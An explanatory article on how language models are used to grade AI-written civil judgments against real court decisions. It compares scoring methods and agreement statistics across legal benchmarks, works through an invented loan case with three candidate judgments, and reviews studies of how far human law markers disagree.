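# Using language models to grade free-form civil judgments: how well they agree with human assessors, and where they go wrong

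## What is being graded when a model writes a civil judgment?

A civil judgment is a court's written decision in a dispute between private parties, such as a lender and a borrower or a landlord and a tenant. Given an account of the case, a large language model can now write such a decision, including the court's reasoning and the orders that follow from it. To assess these texts, researchers usually compare them with what the real court decided. Lawyers can make that comparison, but it takes time and money, so researchers often use a second language model instead.

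The candidate judgment is the decision that the first model writes. The reference judgment is the real court's decision, which the candidate is compared against. The grader is the language model that reads both and scores the candidate. Many papers call the grader an "LLM-as-a-judge", but here "judge" refers only to the human judges who wrote the reference judgments.

### The parts of a civil judgment

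Much of the research on written judgments uses Chinese ones, which the courts publish in a national online repository and write to a fairly fixed pattern. *ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a test set of 3,462 Chinese judgments, divides the document into six parts: a header, the background, the findings of fact, the reasoning, the judgment proper and a footer. The header and footer are formalities (court, case number, parties, rights of appeal), and the substance is in the four parts between them. Courts elsewhere arrange and name these parts differently.

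The background sets out the claims, meaning what the plaintiff asks the court to order, such as repayment of a sum, interest on it, and payment of the court fees. It also records the defence. The claims set the limits of the case, because a civil court rules only on the claims before it. The findings of fact state what the court concludes happened after weighing the evidence. The reasoning applies the law to those facts and explains why each claim succeeds or fails. The operative part comes last and states the court's orders, including who must do or pay what, and which claims fail.

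The operative part is what a creditor can enforce, and it is short. Across all case types in ChJGBench, the reasoning and the operative part together average about 715 Chinese characters, of which the operative part is 120.

A model tested on ChJGBench receives the header, the background and the court's own findings of fact, and has to write the rest of the judgment. A good grade on a test like this is therefore a grade for applying the law to facts that a judge has already established. In a trial, the facts must also be established from the evidence, and judges usually settle them only when they reach the judgment (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024, *Legal Fact Prediction*). When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the claims and the parties' evidence, it predicted the result of 50.7% of claims correctly, compared with 55.8% when it had the court's facts. The size of the loss may depend on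 the type of dispute. *Legal Judgment Prediction with Multi-Stage Case Representation Learning* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports almost no difference in private lending cases. Its purpose-built model scored 86.5% from the claims and the courtroom debate and 86.6% from the judge's summary of the facts (on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and wrong labels).

### Why a civil outcome is harder to score than a sentence

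In criminal sentences, there is little doubt about which numbers to compare, though one can dispute how to score them. *JuDGE* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of Chinese criminal judgments, uses fixed text patterns to extract the prison term and the fine from each document. For each number, it divides the difference between the candidate judgment and the court's by the larger of the two, then subtracts the result from one. If the court imposed twelve months and the candidate ten, the score is 1 − 2/12, or about 0.83.

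Civil judgments don't have a fixed set of fields to grade. In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) note that these judgments may differ in their claims, in who is liable and in what form, in the sums, and in the number of separate orders, so they consider matching fixed fields insufficient.

Partial success is also the normal result in some collections. Liu and colleagues gathered 657 first-instance civil cases from China, in which plaintiffs brought 2.48 claims on average and as many as nine. The plaintiff won everything in 166 cases, lost everything in 94 and won in part in the other 397. These partial wins can vary widely. In one case, a landlord sued a restaurant tenant for 142,082 yuan in unpaid rent, fees, clawed-back discounts and penalties, and the parties disagreed about when the tenant had moved out. The court awarded 35,752 yuan, about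 a quarter of the amount sought, and ordered the landlord to pay 1,224 yuan of the 1,571 yuan court fee. The dataset labels both claims "partially supported", as it would have if the landlord had won 140,000 yuan.

Interest adds another difficulty because the court often orders a rate and a starting date rather than a sum. *De-Biased Court's View Generation with Causality* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a case in which a lender sought repayment of 30,000 with overdue interest at 2.4% per month. The court upheld the principal, found no evidence for the rate, and set interest at 5.6% per year. On an unpaid principal of 30,000, that is 1,680 a year instead of 8,640. If a candidate gets the principal right but the rate wrong, the error in the total owed grows until the borrower pays.

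The claims also depend on one another. Ma and colleagues describe a loan case in which one claim depended on whether the borrower took out the loan while married. A mistake on a point like that can make several orders wrong, and it is unclear whether a grader should count it once or several times.

Criminal cases can also have several parties. *Multi-Defendant Legal Judgment Prediction via Hierarchical Reasoning* (2023) covers criminal cases with 3.39 defendants on average, and in 89.58% of them the defendants received different results on at least one point. But each result consists of a charge, a statutory article and a term. A civil court can make two defendants liable in separate shares, make one liable only if the other fails to pay, or hold them jointly liable. If they are jointly liable, the creditor may collect the whole sum from either, but only once, so adding up what each defendant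 owes would count the debt twice.

An invented case brings most of this together in a small space. A lender claims 120,000 from a borrower and a guarantor jointly. The court orders the borrower to pay 108,000 and dismisses the claim against the guarantor. Three models write candidate judgments:

- Candidate A orders the borrower to pay 120,000 and dismisses the claim against the guarantor.
- Candidate B holds the borrower and the guarantor both liable for 108,000.
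- Candidate C dismisses everything.

A lawyer who understood all three candidates could still hesitate over which is closest to the court's judgment, but a scoring method has to rank them. Candidate A has the right person paying the wrong sum. Candidate B has the right sum, but a person who owed nothing now owes 108,000. Candidate C is clearly very bad for the lender, but for the guarantor it is no different from the real judgment. If the borrower has no money, the lender will care far more about the guarantor than about the missing 12,000.

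### From choosing a label to writing the decision

For a long time, researchers avoided this question by setting programs a simpler task. Legal judgment prediction was mostly classification, in which a program read the facts of a case and chose from a fixed list. The earlier systems that Ma and colleagues compare mainly predicted the charge, the applicable article of law and the prison term in criminal cases. Ma and colleagues predicted the outcome of each claim in civil cases, using more than 70,000 court records.

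Checking a model's label against the court's takes one line of code, but a label leaves out parts of the judgment, and tests that use labels sometimes leave out certain cases too. *LAiW* (2023), a benchmark for Chinese legal language models, reused the data of Ma and colleagues but kept only cases with a single claim. The model had to answer A for support, B for partial support or C for opposition. This makes the test clean but removes the combination of claims that makes civil outcomes difficult.

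The move to written decisions began before the current generation of models. In 2020 Wu and colleagues trained a system to write the "court's view" in private-lending cases, which consists of the rationale and the answer to the plaintiff's claims. For training, they still reduced each outcome to two values, treating a judgment as "supported" only if the court accepted every claim. JuDGE then set the task of writing a complete judgment document from the facts, for criminal cases only, and *JUSTICE* (2026) defines the task in much the same way. ChJGBench included the reasoning and operative part of 1,650 civil judgments in the same benchmark as criminal and administrative ones.

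Results there suggest that civil cases are harder for the models as well as for those who score them, although the gap varies with what is being scored. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best of nine models on average, scored 0.746 for citing the right statutes in criminal cases and 0.595 in civil ones. Its scores for identifying the disputed issues were almost equal (0.823 and 0.812).

*LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations with laypeople, still requires the model to label each claim as supported, partially supported or dismissed. A single line of code can check a label, but not a free-text judgment, which contains the sums, parties and conditions that a label omits.

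### What word overlap misses

The obvious shortcut is to measure how closely the candidate's wording matches that of the court's judgment, the reference. BLEU and ROUGE, two standard measures in research on machine translation and summarisation, both count shared n-grams, which are runs of one or more words. According to *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), BLEU mainly measures how much of the candidate appears in the reference, while ROUGE mainly measures how much of the reference appears in the candidate. A variant, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps.

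Word overlap gives every word equal weight, but a few words in the operative part determine the whole decision. For example, a reference might read, "The court orders the borrower to pay 108,000 and dismisses the claim against the guarantor." Changing "dismisses" to "allows" makes the guarantor liable, yet fourteen of the fifteen words still match, for a ROUGE recall of 93%. A candidate that reads "Judgment for the lender against the borrower alone, in the sum of 108,000" reaches the court's result but matches only six words, for a recall of 40%. The problem is worse in a whole judgment, because the operative part is a small share of the text.

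Wu and colleagues saw this when they compared their system with an older text generator on private-lending cases. The two had similar ROUGE-L scores, 50.8 for the new system and 48.8 for the old one. Five annotators with legal backgrounds then read the outputs for 500 cases and scored the decision from 1 (totally wrong) to 5 (totally correct). Where the real court had rejected at least one claim, the new system averaged 3.24 and the old one 1.78. The mix of cases explains part of the discrepancy between ROUGE-L and the annotators, because the plaintiff won completely in about 76% of the test set, and the annotators also saw little difference between the systems on those cases. But when the annotators' scores are weighted to the same mix, the old system is still about half a point behind. In one example, which is close to the invented loan case, a plaintiff wanted 495,000 from one defendant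 and asked that another repay it jointly. The court rejected the claim against the second defendant for lack of evidence, but the older generator upheld the plaintiff's claim in fluent legal prose and never mentioned the second defendant.

Measures that compare meaning instead of words can also miss a change in legal force. They use embeddings, numerical representations of text that a neural network learns, and BERTScore is the best known. *LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) tested seven of them on Quebec statutes, not judgments. It used 373 small edits that reversed the legal force of a sentence but kept nearly all its words, for instance by changing *doit* (must) to *peut* (may). It then calculated how far each measure's score fell, as a share of the gap between its scores for an identical sentence and an unrelated one. The seven measures fell by between 2.2% and 3.9% of that gap. A language model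 prompted to grade the same pairs did better, falling by 37%, but it still gave the reversed sentences an average of 6.69 out of 10.

*CaseSumm* (Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues, 2025) found a related problem in summaries of US Supreme Court opinions. A small model trained on the Court's official summaries scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo on ROUGE-L (26.4 to 21.9), but law students who read the opinions found at least one factual error in roughly a fifth of the small model's summaries. One summary stated that a lower court had held the Texas death penalty scheme unconstitutional, when that court had rejected every ground the prisoner raised.

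Overlap scores do carry some information about quality. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal problem-solving, ROUGE correlated at 0.68 with the grades that human reviewers gave to 45 written solutions. Those solutions are exercises, not judgments, and the reviewers graded against the same reference answers that ROUGE used. Still, the figure is plausible, because a text that covers the right issues tends to share vocabulary with a good answer. But overlap cannot reliably separate two competent-looking judgments that differ in who has to pay.

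### How to measure agreement

Researchers have to show that a grader does better, usually by having human assessors (lawyers, law students or other trained people) score the same texts and checking how well their scores match the grader's. "Match" can mean several things, and studies measure it with different statistics that are not interchangeable.

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two assessors give the same verdict. It is easy to understand but can be inflated easily. If a lawyer accepts 80 of 100 candidate judgments, a grader that accepts all 100 without reading them agrees with the lawyer 80% of the time.

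Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each assessor accepted judgments at their own overall rate but chose them at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. For the grader that accepts everything, p_o and p_e are both 0.80, so kappa is 0. Suppose a second grader accepts 80 judgments, including 72 of the 80 that the lawyer accepted. The two also agree on 12 rejections, so p_o is 0.84. Since p_e is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, kappa is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. Raw agreement is only four points higher than for the first grader, even though only the second agrees with the lawyer more often than chance predicts. Su and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.80 for pairs of law students who decided whether each of 2,574 criminal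 judgments was fit for their dataset.

Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike. That suits a verdict of pass or fail, but less so an ordered scale such as upheld, partially upheld and rejected, where confusing the two ends is worse than missing by one step. Weighted kappa assigns each disagreement a cost that grows with its distance:

κ_w = 1 − (observed cost of disagreement) / (cost expected by chance)

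With linear weights, a two-step disagreement counts twice as much as a one-step disagreement, and with quadratic weights four times as much. How differences are weighted can considerably change how strong the agreement appears. For five law students rating simplified insurance clauses from 1 to 10, Baral calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two assessors, as 0.104 when every difference counted equally and 0.325 when the order of the scale was taken into account.

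Correlation measures whether the two assessors' scores rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation measures how close the pairs of scores lie to a straight line, and Spearman's does the same for the rank order. Both run from −1 to 1. Neither requires the scores to be equal, because the calculation removes each assessor's average and spread. If a lawyer gives four judgments 2, 4, 5 and 7 out of 10 and a grader gives them 5, 7, 8 and 10, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the grader scores each judgment three points higher. With a pass mark of 6, the grader would pass three of the judgments and the lawyer would pass only one.

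Real graders show milder versions of this. The scores from the language model that Baral tested on the insurance clauses had a correlation of 0.755 with the students' average rating, which is high for such a task, but the model's typical error (the root mean square, which weights large misses more heavily) was 2.93 points on the ten-point scale. When Baral used separate training data to fit a conversion from the model's scale to the students', the error fell to 1.57 points. Much of the original error therefore came from where the model placed its scores on the scale, which correlation does not measure.

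One form of the intraclass correlation can detect this. The intraclass correlation divides the variation due to real differences between the judgments by the total variation in the scores. The "absolute agreement" form includes any constant difference between the assessors in that total, so a generous grader lowers the result. The "consistency" form leaves that difference out. For the four judgments above, the consistency form gives 1 and the absolute agreement form gives about 0.49. If a study reports an intraclass correlation without naming the form, readers can't tell from it whether the grader's scores are at the right level.

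## How does a grader turn two judgments into a score?

Graders produce scores in three main ways. In whole-judgment scoring, the grader reads the candidate and the reference together and gives marks directly. In summarise-then-compare, the grader reduces each judgment to a short statement of the outcome and decides whether the two statements match. In extract-and-compare, the grader pulls defined items out of each judgment, such as who must pay and how much, and ordinary code computes the score from them.

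The invented loan case shows how much this choice matters. The court ordered the borrower to pay 108,000 of the 120,000 claimed and ordered no payment from the guarantor. Candidate A orders the borrower alone to pay 120,000, B holds both liable for 108,000, and C dismisses the whole claim.

### Whole-judgment scoring

Chen and colleagues use whole-judgment scoring for simulated Chinese civil trials, in which language models play the court and the parties. Their grader, the model Kimi-K2.5, compares each simulated judgment with the real one and marks it on five dimensions. A fixed formula combines the marks:

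S = 0.35 × conclusion + 0.20 × liable parties + 0.25 × amounts + 0.10 × legal basis + 0.10 × multiple items

"Conclusion" measures whether the result is consistent with the court's. "Liable parties" covers who is liable and how the judgment divides liability between them, and "multiple items" covers cases with several parties or several orders. The result, the sums and the division of liability carry most of the weight. A judgment that reaches the right result under the wrong articles of law can lose at most a tenth of the maximum score on the legal-basis dimension.

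The paper does not print the grading prompt or explain what each mark means, although it links to its code. Its reported averages for single dimensions range from 3.77 to 6.63, so the scale probably has ten points. On that assumption, a grader might mark the three loan candidates as follows. The marks are invented, but the weights are real.

| Dimension | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
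| Conclusion | 0.35 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Liable parties | 0.20 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Amounts | 0.25 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Legal basis | 0.10 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Multiple items | 0.10 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| **Weighted total** | | **7.65** | **5.50** | **1.85** |

This ranking is defensible, but another grader could reasonably put B ahead of A. That grader might give A only 4 for its conclusion, because A allows the claim against the borrower in full and the court allowed it only in part, and give B an 8, because B's order against the borrower is exactly the court's. With nothing else changed, A's overall score falls to 6.60 and B's rises to 6.90. Both readings fit the dimension's name, "judgment conclusion consistency", and the formula gives no reason to prefer either.

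The dimensions also overlap. B's only mistake is holding the guarantor liable, but the grader can count it under conclusion, liable parties and multiple items, which together carry 0.65 of the weight. It could also count it under amounts, since B makes the guarantor owe 108,000 instead of nothing. If that halved B's mark for amounts, the total would fall by another 1.25 points. The points lost for an error therefore depend on how many dimensions the grader counts it under, as well as on the published weights.

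Chen and colleagues ran the grader at temperature 0, so it picked the most probable next word each time. This reduces variation between runs, but if the grader interprets "conclusion" oddly, it will do so in much the same way every time.

This looseness lets the grader take account of details that no designer listed in advance. For example, if a court orders a neighbour to remove a wall, or makes a guarantor pay only if the borrower cannot, a model that reads both judgments in full can detect that the candidate judgment left out the order or the condition.

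### Summarise-then-compare

Two full judgments are hard to compare because they are long and much of their text has no bearing on the outcome, so a grader can condense the outcome first. *ASP2LJ* (2025), a judgment-prediction framework that uses simulated lawyers, does this for civil and administrative cases, where outcomes are too varied to extract with fixed text patterns. GPT-4o summarises the answer as several points and decides how many of them are correct. For criminal cases, the framework's code uses fixed patterns to find the charge, prison term and fine.

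The prompt includes an example from a loan case. Two of the results in the example are that the defendant should return a loan of 200,000 yuan and pay interest at 6% a year from 20 December 2021 to 19 October 2023. These results keep the sum, the rate and both dates, but neither covers the litigation costs that the example's judgment text also mentions.

The score can depend on which points the summary keeps. In the loan case, a full list for the reference has two points: the borrower must pay 108,000, and the claim against the guarantor fails. A gets only the second right and B only the first, so each scores one out of two. C is harder to score because its only point is that all claims fail. A strict grader would match that to neither reference point, while a literal one would credit C with dismissing the claim against the guarantor, which would tie it with A and B.

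If the summary records only what the defendants must do, as both results in the *ASP2LJ* example do, it omits the dismissal, and the reference has a single point, that the borrower must pay 108,000. B contains that point and A does not, so B now scores higher, even though it makes the wrong person liable and A only gets the sum wrong by 12,000. A still shorter summary, "the lender won in part", would fit the reference, A and B equally well.

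The score also depends on which list the grader counts from. *Towards an Automated Pointwise Evaluation Metric for Generated Long-Form Legal Summaries* (Tan, Grail and Quartey, 2024) scores summaries of UK Supreme Court decisions against the court's own press summaries by splitting both texts into points and looking for matches. Recall is the share of the reference's points that appear in the candidate, and precision is the share of the candidate's points that appear in the reference. The paper concentrates on recall, which suits summaries because the main risk is leaving out something important. In a judgment, however, an extra order can be as serious as a missing one. If the reference has only the one point about the borrower, B has perfect recall, but its precision is one half because it also includes an order against the guarantor.

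Points can also be too short to keep their meaning. In one sentence from Tan and colleagues, the Court of Appeal disagrees with the High Court's conclusion that certain online listings did not target UK consumers. Earlier methods, developed for news, would split this into single clauses. One would record a disagreement without its subject, and the other would state as fact that the listings did not target UK consumers, which is the view the Court of Appeal rejected. A civil order can lose its meaning in the same way. If a summary shortens "The guarantor must pay whatever the lender cannot recover from the borrower" to "the guarantor must pay", it omits the limit on what the guarantor owes.

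Tan and colleagues therefore used longer points and gave the grader more context. For each pair of points, their prompt supplies the whole reference summary and the points immediately before and after. The model writes a one-sentence explanation and then answers yes or no. Code then limits each candidate point to one matching reference point. Otherwise, a vague statement such as "the claim succeeds in part" could earn credit several times.

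Counterclaims are also often lost when a judgment is reduced to a single label. A counterclaim is a claim that the defendant brings against the plaintiff in the same case, so a judgment can order payments in both directions. In *Automatic Information Extraction From Employment Tribunal Judgements Using Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 had to express the outcome of UK employment cases in one label. When the claims of both sides succeeded, it answered "partially wins", the label meant for a claimant who wins some claims and loses others. When the respondent (the defendant) succeeded on a counterclaim, it answered "claimant loses", which does not distinguish a claimant who receives nothing from one who has to pay the other side.

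GPT-4 was also inconsistent in labelling withdrawn claims. It labelled most of these cases "claimant loses" but 16 "other", and the researchers counted those 16 as mistakes. If a grader compared two summaries, this kind of inconsistency would make two judgments with the same result appear not to match.

Suppose the borrower in the loan case had counterclaimed 20,000 for equipment that the lender took away, and the court had allowed it. The lender would end up with 88,000 instead of 108,000, but a candidate that ignored the counterclaim would still match the summary "the borrower must repay 108,000".

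### Extract-and-compare

In extract-and-compare, the designers choose in advance which items to compare, so the grader has less freedom to decide what matters. Hu and colleagues adopted it because they consider direct scoring by a language model subjective and unstable for long judgments. Their grader, Qwen3-Plus, assesses the overall outcome of a civil judgment, the payments, the statutes cited, the disputed issues and the reasons. For the first three, it reads one judgment at a time and returns a label for the outcome, names and sums for the payments, and a list of statutes, which code then compares between the two judgments.

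The outcome label has three values. "Upheld" means that every claim the court decided succeeded in full, "rejected" means that none succeeded even in part, and "partially upheld" covers everything in between. If the reasoning and the operative part contradict each other, the grader must follow the operative part. In the loan case, the reference is "partially upheld". A dismisses the claim against the guarantor and B awards less than the lender asked for, so both are also "partially upheld" and count as correct. C is "rejected", which is wrong.

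Code turns the labels into a score with macro-F1. It first calculates two figures for each label across all cases. Precision is the share of the model's uses of the label that are right, and recall is the share of the cases with that label that the model finds. These combine into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three F1 values, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one. In 397 of the 657 cases that Liu and colleagues collected, the plaintiff won in part. A model that always answered "partially upheld" would have an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of only 0.25, because its F1 would be 0.75 for that label and 0 for the other two.

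The payment score supplies the sums that the label leaves out. The grader lists each person or company that must pay and the total each one owes. For every obligor (the party who owes) in the reference, code compares the candidate's sum a with the court's sum b, using the formula already described for prison terms:

score = 1 − |a − b| / max(a, b)

This is the same as dividing the smaller sum by the larger. A candidate that awards half the correct sum and one that awards double both score 0.5. In the restaurant lease described earlier, a candidate that awarded 140,000 yuan instead of the court's 35,752 would score only 0.26 on payment, even though its outcome label was correct.

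Code averages the scores over the obligors in each case and then over the cases. Within a case, every obligor has the same weight, regardless of how much they owe. If a company owes a million and its director owes a thousand, an error about the director counts as much as an error about the company.

For the loan case, the reference contains one entry, the borrower with 108,000:

- Candidate A has the borrower with 120,000 and scores 108,000/120,000, or 0.90.
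- Candidate B has the borrower with 108,000 and the guarantor with 108,000. The borrower's entry scores 1, and the code ignores the guarantor, who is not in the reference. B scores 1.00.
- Candidate C has no entries. A missing obligor scores 0, so C scores 0.

B therefore gets a perfect payment score for a judgment that wrongly orders someone to pay 108,000. Hu and colleagues state explicitly that obligors who appear only in the candidate do not count. The payment score also applies only to cases in which the court ordered at least one payment. If the court dismissed every claim and the candidate awarded the plaintiff a million, the outcome label would reflect the error but the payment score would not.

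Under the instructions for extracting sums, the grader uses a stated total if there is one and otherwise adds up the stated amounts, in whole yuan. The instructions have no rule for a common kind of order, in which the court expresses interest as a rate and a starting date. If the grader leaves this interest out, a candidate with the right principal but the wrong rate gets full marks, even when the two rates differ as much as they do in the private loan case that Wu and colleagues reproduce.

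There is also no rule for recording joint liability. When two defendants jointly owe 108,000, the grader could enter the full sum under each name, split it between them, or create a single entry for both. Code matches the entries by name, so identical orders could score 0 if the grader records one as a joint entry and the other as separate entries.

The instructions exclude litigation costs and cover counterclaims only in part. The outcome label covers only the plaintiff's claims, but the payment list can include anyone the court orders to pay, so a lender ordered to pay the borrower 20,000 would have an entry.

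Scoring the cited statutes leaves the least room for interpretation. The grader lists every article that the candidate cites, and code looks for exact matches with the court's list, allowing for different names of the same statute. If the court cites four articles and the candidate cites three, two of which match, F1 is 0.57. An article that the court did not cite earns no credit, even if it would have supported the result equally well.

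### Matching issues and reasons

Two courts rarely describe a disputed issue or a reason in identical words, so exact matching fails for these parts, and Hu and colleagues use semantic matching instead. The grader first extracts separate lists of issues and reasons from each judgment, broken down as finely as is reasonable. It then compares every reference item with every candidate item and labels each pair as equivalent (1), partially equivalent (0.5) or not equivalent (0) in legal meaning.

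Code searches for the one-to-one pairing of items with the highest total value, W. With m items in the reference and n in the candidate, the score is

score = 2W / (m + n)

The formula penalises omissions and superfluous items because a missing item adds to m and a superfluous one adds to n, but neither adds to W.

Suppose the court in the loan case gave three reasons: the loan contract was valid, a payment of 12,000 had reduced the principal, and the lender had sued the guarantor too late. B agrees on the first two but finds that the lender sued in time. Its third reason is not equivalent to the court's, so W is 2 and the score is 4/6, or 0.67.

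A agrees that the contract was valid and that the lender sued the guarantor too late, but finds that the 12,000 went towards interest and left the principal untouched. The label for that last reason is debatable. It could be "partially equivalent", because it shares the court's premise that 12,000 was paid, or "not equivalent", because it reaches an incompatible conclusion. A scores 0.83 with the first label and 0.67, the same as B, with the second.

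The issues are easier to match, but they reveal less about the outcome because they are only the questions to be decided. Here they are how much the borrower still owes and whether the guarantor is liable. All three candidates could address both questions and score 1.00, even though C answers the first one wrongly.

Together, these rules are very lenient towards B. It has the right outcome label, a perfect payment score and possibly a perfect score for issues. The mistake about the guarantor can lower only its score for reasons and perhaps its score for statutes. An unnecessary fourth reason would lower B's score for reasons from 0.67 to 0.57, but its unnecessary debtor doesn't lower its payment score.

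Separate scores are still more informative than a single mark. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a criminal case in which the court convicted the defendant of theft, but the conviction in the candidate judgment was for fraud. ROUGE-L was 0.70 and BERTScore 0.91 because the two texts share most of their formulaic language. A language model that scored the whole judgment gave it 3 out of 10. The separate scores were 0 for the charge, 0.25 for statutes, 0.10 for issues and 0.15 for reasons. The whole-judgment score also showed that the answer was bad, so the separate scores mainly help to locate the errors.

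### One label for each claim

A single outcome label doesn't show which claims succeeded, so *LexPilot* labels each claim separately. The texts it grades are answers to people seeking legal advice, not judgments, but the court's decision on each claim still serves as the reference. The model under test writes its prediction in free text. The grader, DeepSeek-R1, receives that answer with a numbered or line-by-line list of the plaintiff's claims and labels each one "supported", "partially supported" or "dismissed", in the same order.

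Several instructions cover wording that could mislead the grader. "Partially supported" must mean that the plaintiff gets part of the sum or part of what they asked for. Saying that a claim will "likely" succeed expresses uncertainty about the prediction, so it does not by itself count as partial support. The grader must label court fees only if the plaintiff's list includes them, and otherwise ignore predictions about them. Counterclaims do not arise because the dataset excludes judgments that contain them.

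Code then compares the labels with the court's, using quadratic weighted kappa over all 657 claims in the 432 cases. This metric weights a two-step error four times as heavily as a one-step error. Since the calculation pools the claims, a case with four claims has four times the influence of a case with one.

The loan case's result under this method depends on how the claims list presents the lender's demand. If the demand is a single line, "the borrower and the guarantor shall jointly repay 120,000", the court's label is "partially supported". A and B have the same label, so they count as correct, as they do under the overall outcome label. C's label is one step away from the court's.

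If the list has one line for the borrower's repayment and another for the guarantor's liability for the borrower's debt, the court's labels are "partially supported" and "dismissed". A has "supported" and "dismissed", for a penalty of 1. B has "partially supported" and "supported", for a penalty of 4 because it is two steps off on the guarantor. C has "dismissed" on both lines, for a penalty of 1 because it is one step off on the repayment. Splitting the claims improves the grading by exposing B's mistake, but it also gives A and C the same penalty, although A awards 12,000 too much and C leaves the lender with nothing.

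### What the grader decides and what a reader can check

The three candidates come out in a different order under different rules:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-judgment total (invented marks, out of 10) | 7.65 | 5.50 | 1.85 |
| Overall outcome label | correct | correct | wrong |
| Payment score (out of 1) | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Cost of label errors, two claims (lower is better) | 1 | 4 | 1 |

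Even a grader that understood all three candidates perfectly would rank them differently under different scoring rules. So when two studies disagree about which model writes better judgments, their scoring rules are one of the first things to compare.

Graders also differ in how much weight they give the outcome. Chen and colleagues give 0.90 of the total to the result, the parties, the amounts and the handling of multiple items, and 0.10 to the law. For civil cases, Hu and colleagues take the plain average of five scores: outcome label, payments, statutes, issues and reasons. Only the first two, which make up 0.40 of the total, directly concern the orders. A model that reasons carefully but often gets the amounts wrong would look better on the second scale than on the first.

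In whole-judgment scoring, the grader decides what each dimension means, which errors belong to it and how many marks to deduct for them. A reader can check only the arithmetic. For example, Chen and colleagues report dimension averages of 5.31, 5.44, 4.45, 5.54 and 4.98 for the judgments that Kimi-K2.5 wrote directly from the facts, and the formula gives the stated total of 5.11. A reader who cares more about amounts can also apply other weights. But a reader cannot tell from a mark of 4 for amounts which amount was wrong, or whether the grader overlooked an amount.

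In summarise-then-compare, the grader decides what to keep from each judgment and what counts as a match. If researchers publish the short statements, a lawyer can quickly check each one against its judgment and easily spot a missing guarantor or counterclaim. Readers who see only the number of correct points can't tell whether the judgments agree or the summary left out a difference.

With extract-and-compare, the grader makes narrower decisions, and most of them leave a record. Hu and colleagues and *LexPilot* both print their extraction prompts, so a reader can see that one excludes court fees and the other sometimes includes them. Both groups also compared their graders' output with human labels. The grader also reads the candidate without access to the court's result, so the right answer cannot influence how it interprets an ambiguous candidate. In semantic matching and whole-judgment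 scoring, the grader has both judgments.

Extracted items also allow a reader to change a scoring rule without running the grader again. For example, a reader could score every obligor who appears in either judgment and enter 0 for anyone who owes nothing. The guarantor would then score 0, candidate B would average 0.50, and candidate A would keep its 0.90. This change needs a few lines of code and the lists of names and sums. A whole-judgment score cannot be corrected this way because it does not show which obligors the grader identified.

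However, the score misses errors in anything the grader was not designed to extract. For administrative cases, Hu and colleagues extract non-monetary orders, such as the annulment of an official decision, and match them with the court's, but they have no equivalent for civil cases. If a court orders a tenant to leave a house or a seller to transfer one, and the candidate judgment names the wrong house, there are no payments to compare and the outcome label may still be correct.

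## What can a grader be measured against when lawyers disagree?

Researchers usually test a grader by comparing its scores with those of lawyers. But lawyers disagree with one another, so a grader that matches one of them perfectly cannot match them all. The grader's level of agreement with lawyers means little unless researchers also measure how closely the lawyers agree among themselves.

### How far lawyers agree on the same text

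The most detailed measurements come from law exams, not civil judgments. Klein and Hart (1968), in *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*, used a one-hour question that 16 US law schools had included in their final exams on contract law. The professor at each school supplied five answers, and every professor graded all 80 on a five-point scale. (Klein and Hart's abstract describes one professor per school, while Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of methods for grading legal answers, counts 17 professors.)

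The intraclass correlation for a single professor was 0.58, so only a little over half of the variation in one professor's grades reflected differences between the answers that the professors as a group recognised. The average of all their grades had a reliability of 0.96. Averaging explains the gap, because individual quirks cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability R of the average of k assessors from the reliability r of one:

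R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average of three lawyers' scores for a judgment is a better standard than any one lawyer's score, though still an imperfect one. With a correlation of 0.58 between individual professors' scores, the average of three professors' scores would have a reliability of 0.81, compared with 0.96 for 16 or 17 professors.

Klein and Hart considered 0.58 high agreement, but their other results show that a grader could reach a respectable correlation with law professors while knowing little contract law. Two laymen also graded the answers, and their average grades correlated at 0.63 with the professors' average. Answer length alone correlated at 0.56.

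German examiners mark law exams from 0 to 18 points, and 4 is a pass. Hufeld, in *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* (2024), gave 15 student answers to a mock exam in administrative law to 23 markers. Each marker graded ten answers, so every answer received 15 or 16 grades. The markers had a model solution but no instructions on how to mark. The highest and lowest grades for an answer differed by 6.47 points on average. The smallest gap was 3 points and the largest was 10, for an answer that one marker gave 4 and another gave 14.

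The gap between the highest and lowest grades widens as more people mark an answer, so it overstates how far two typical markers differ. Hufeld also calculated the standard deviation of each answer's grades, which averaged 1.85 points. From this, he estimated that 42% of grades fall within one point of the answer's average and 28% differ from it by more than two.

Markers disagreed just as much about whether an answer should pass. Four of the 15 answers had a failing average, but 27 of the 61 grades for those four were passes. Hufeld could not attribute the spread to a few strict or lenient markers. Some did grade higher or lower overall, but one marker gave two answers their lowest grade and a third answer its highest. Adjusting each marker's grades for general severity would therefore remove only part of the disagreement.

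A rubric, a list of criteria fixed in advance by the examiner, can narrow the spread of grades. In *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata*, Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues (2026) had 14 people mark the same 16 answers to another mock exam in administrative law. Six markers had only the model solution, and their highest and lowest grades were 5.25 points apart on average. The other eight also had a rubric that assigned points to each step of the solution, and their average gap was 2.94 points. A larger group would normally have a wider gap, so group size does not explain this result. For one answer, the markers without the rubric gave between 0 and 6 points, while all eight with it gave 2 or 3.

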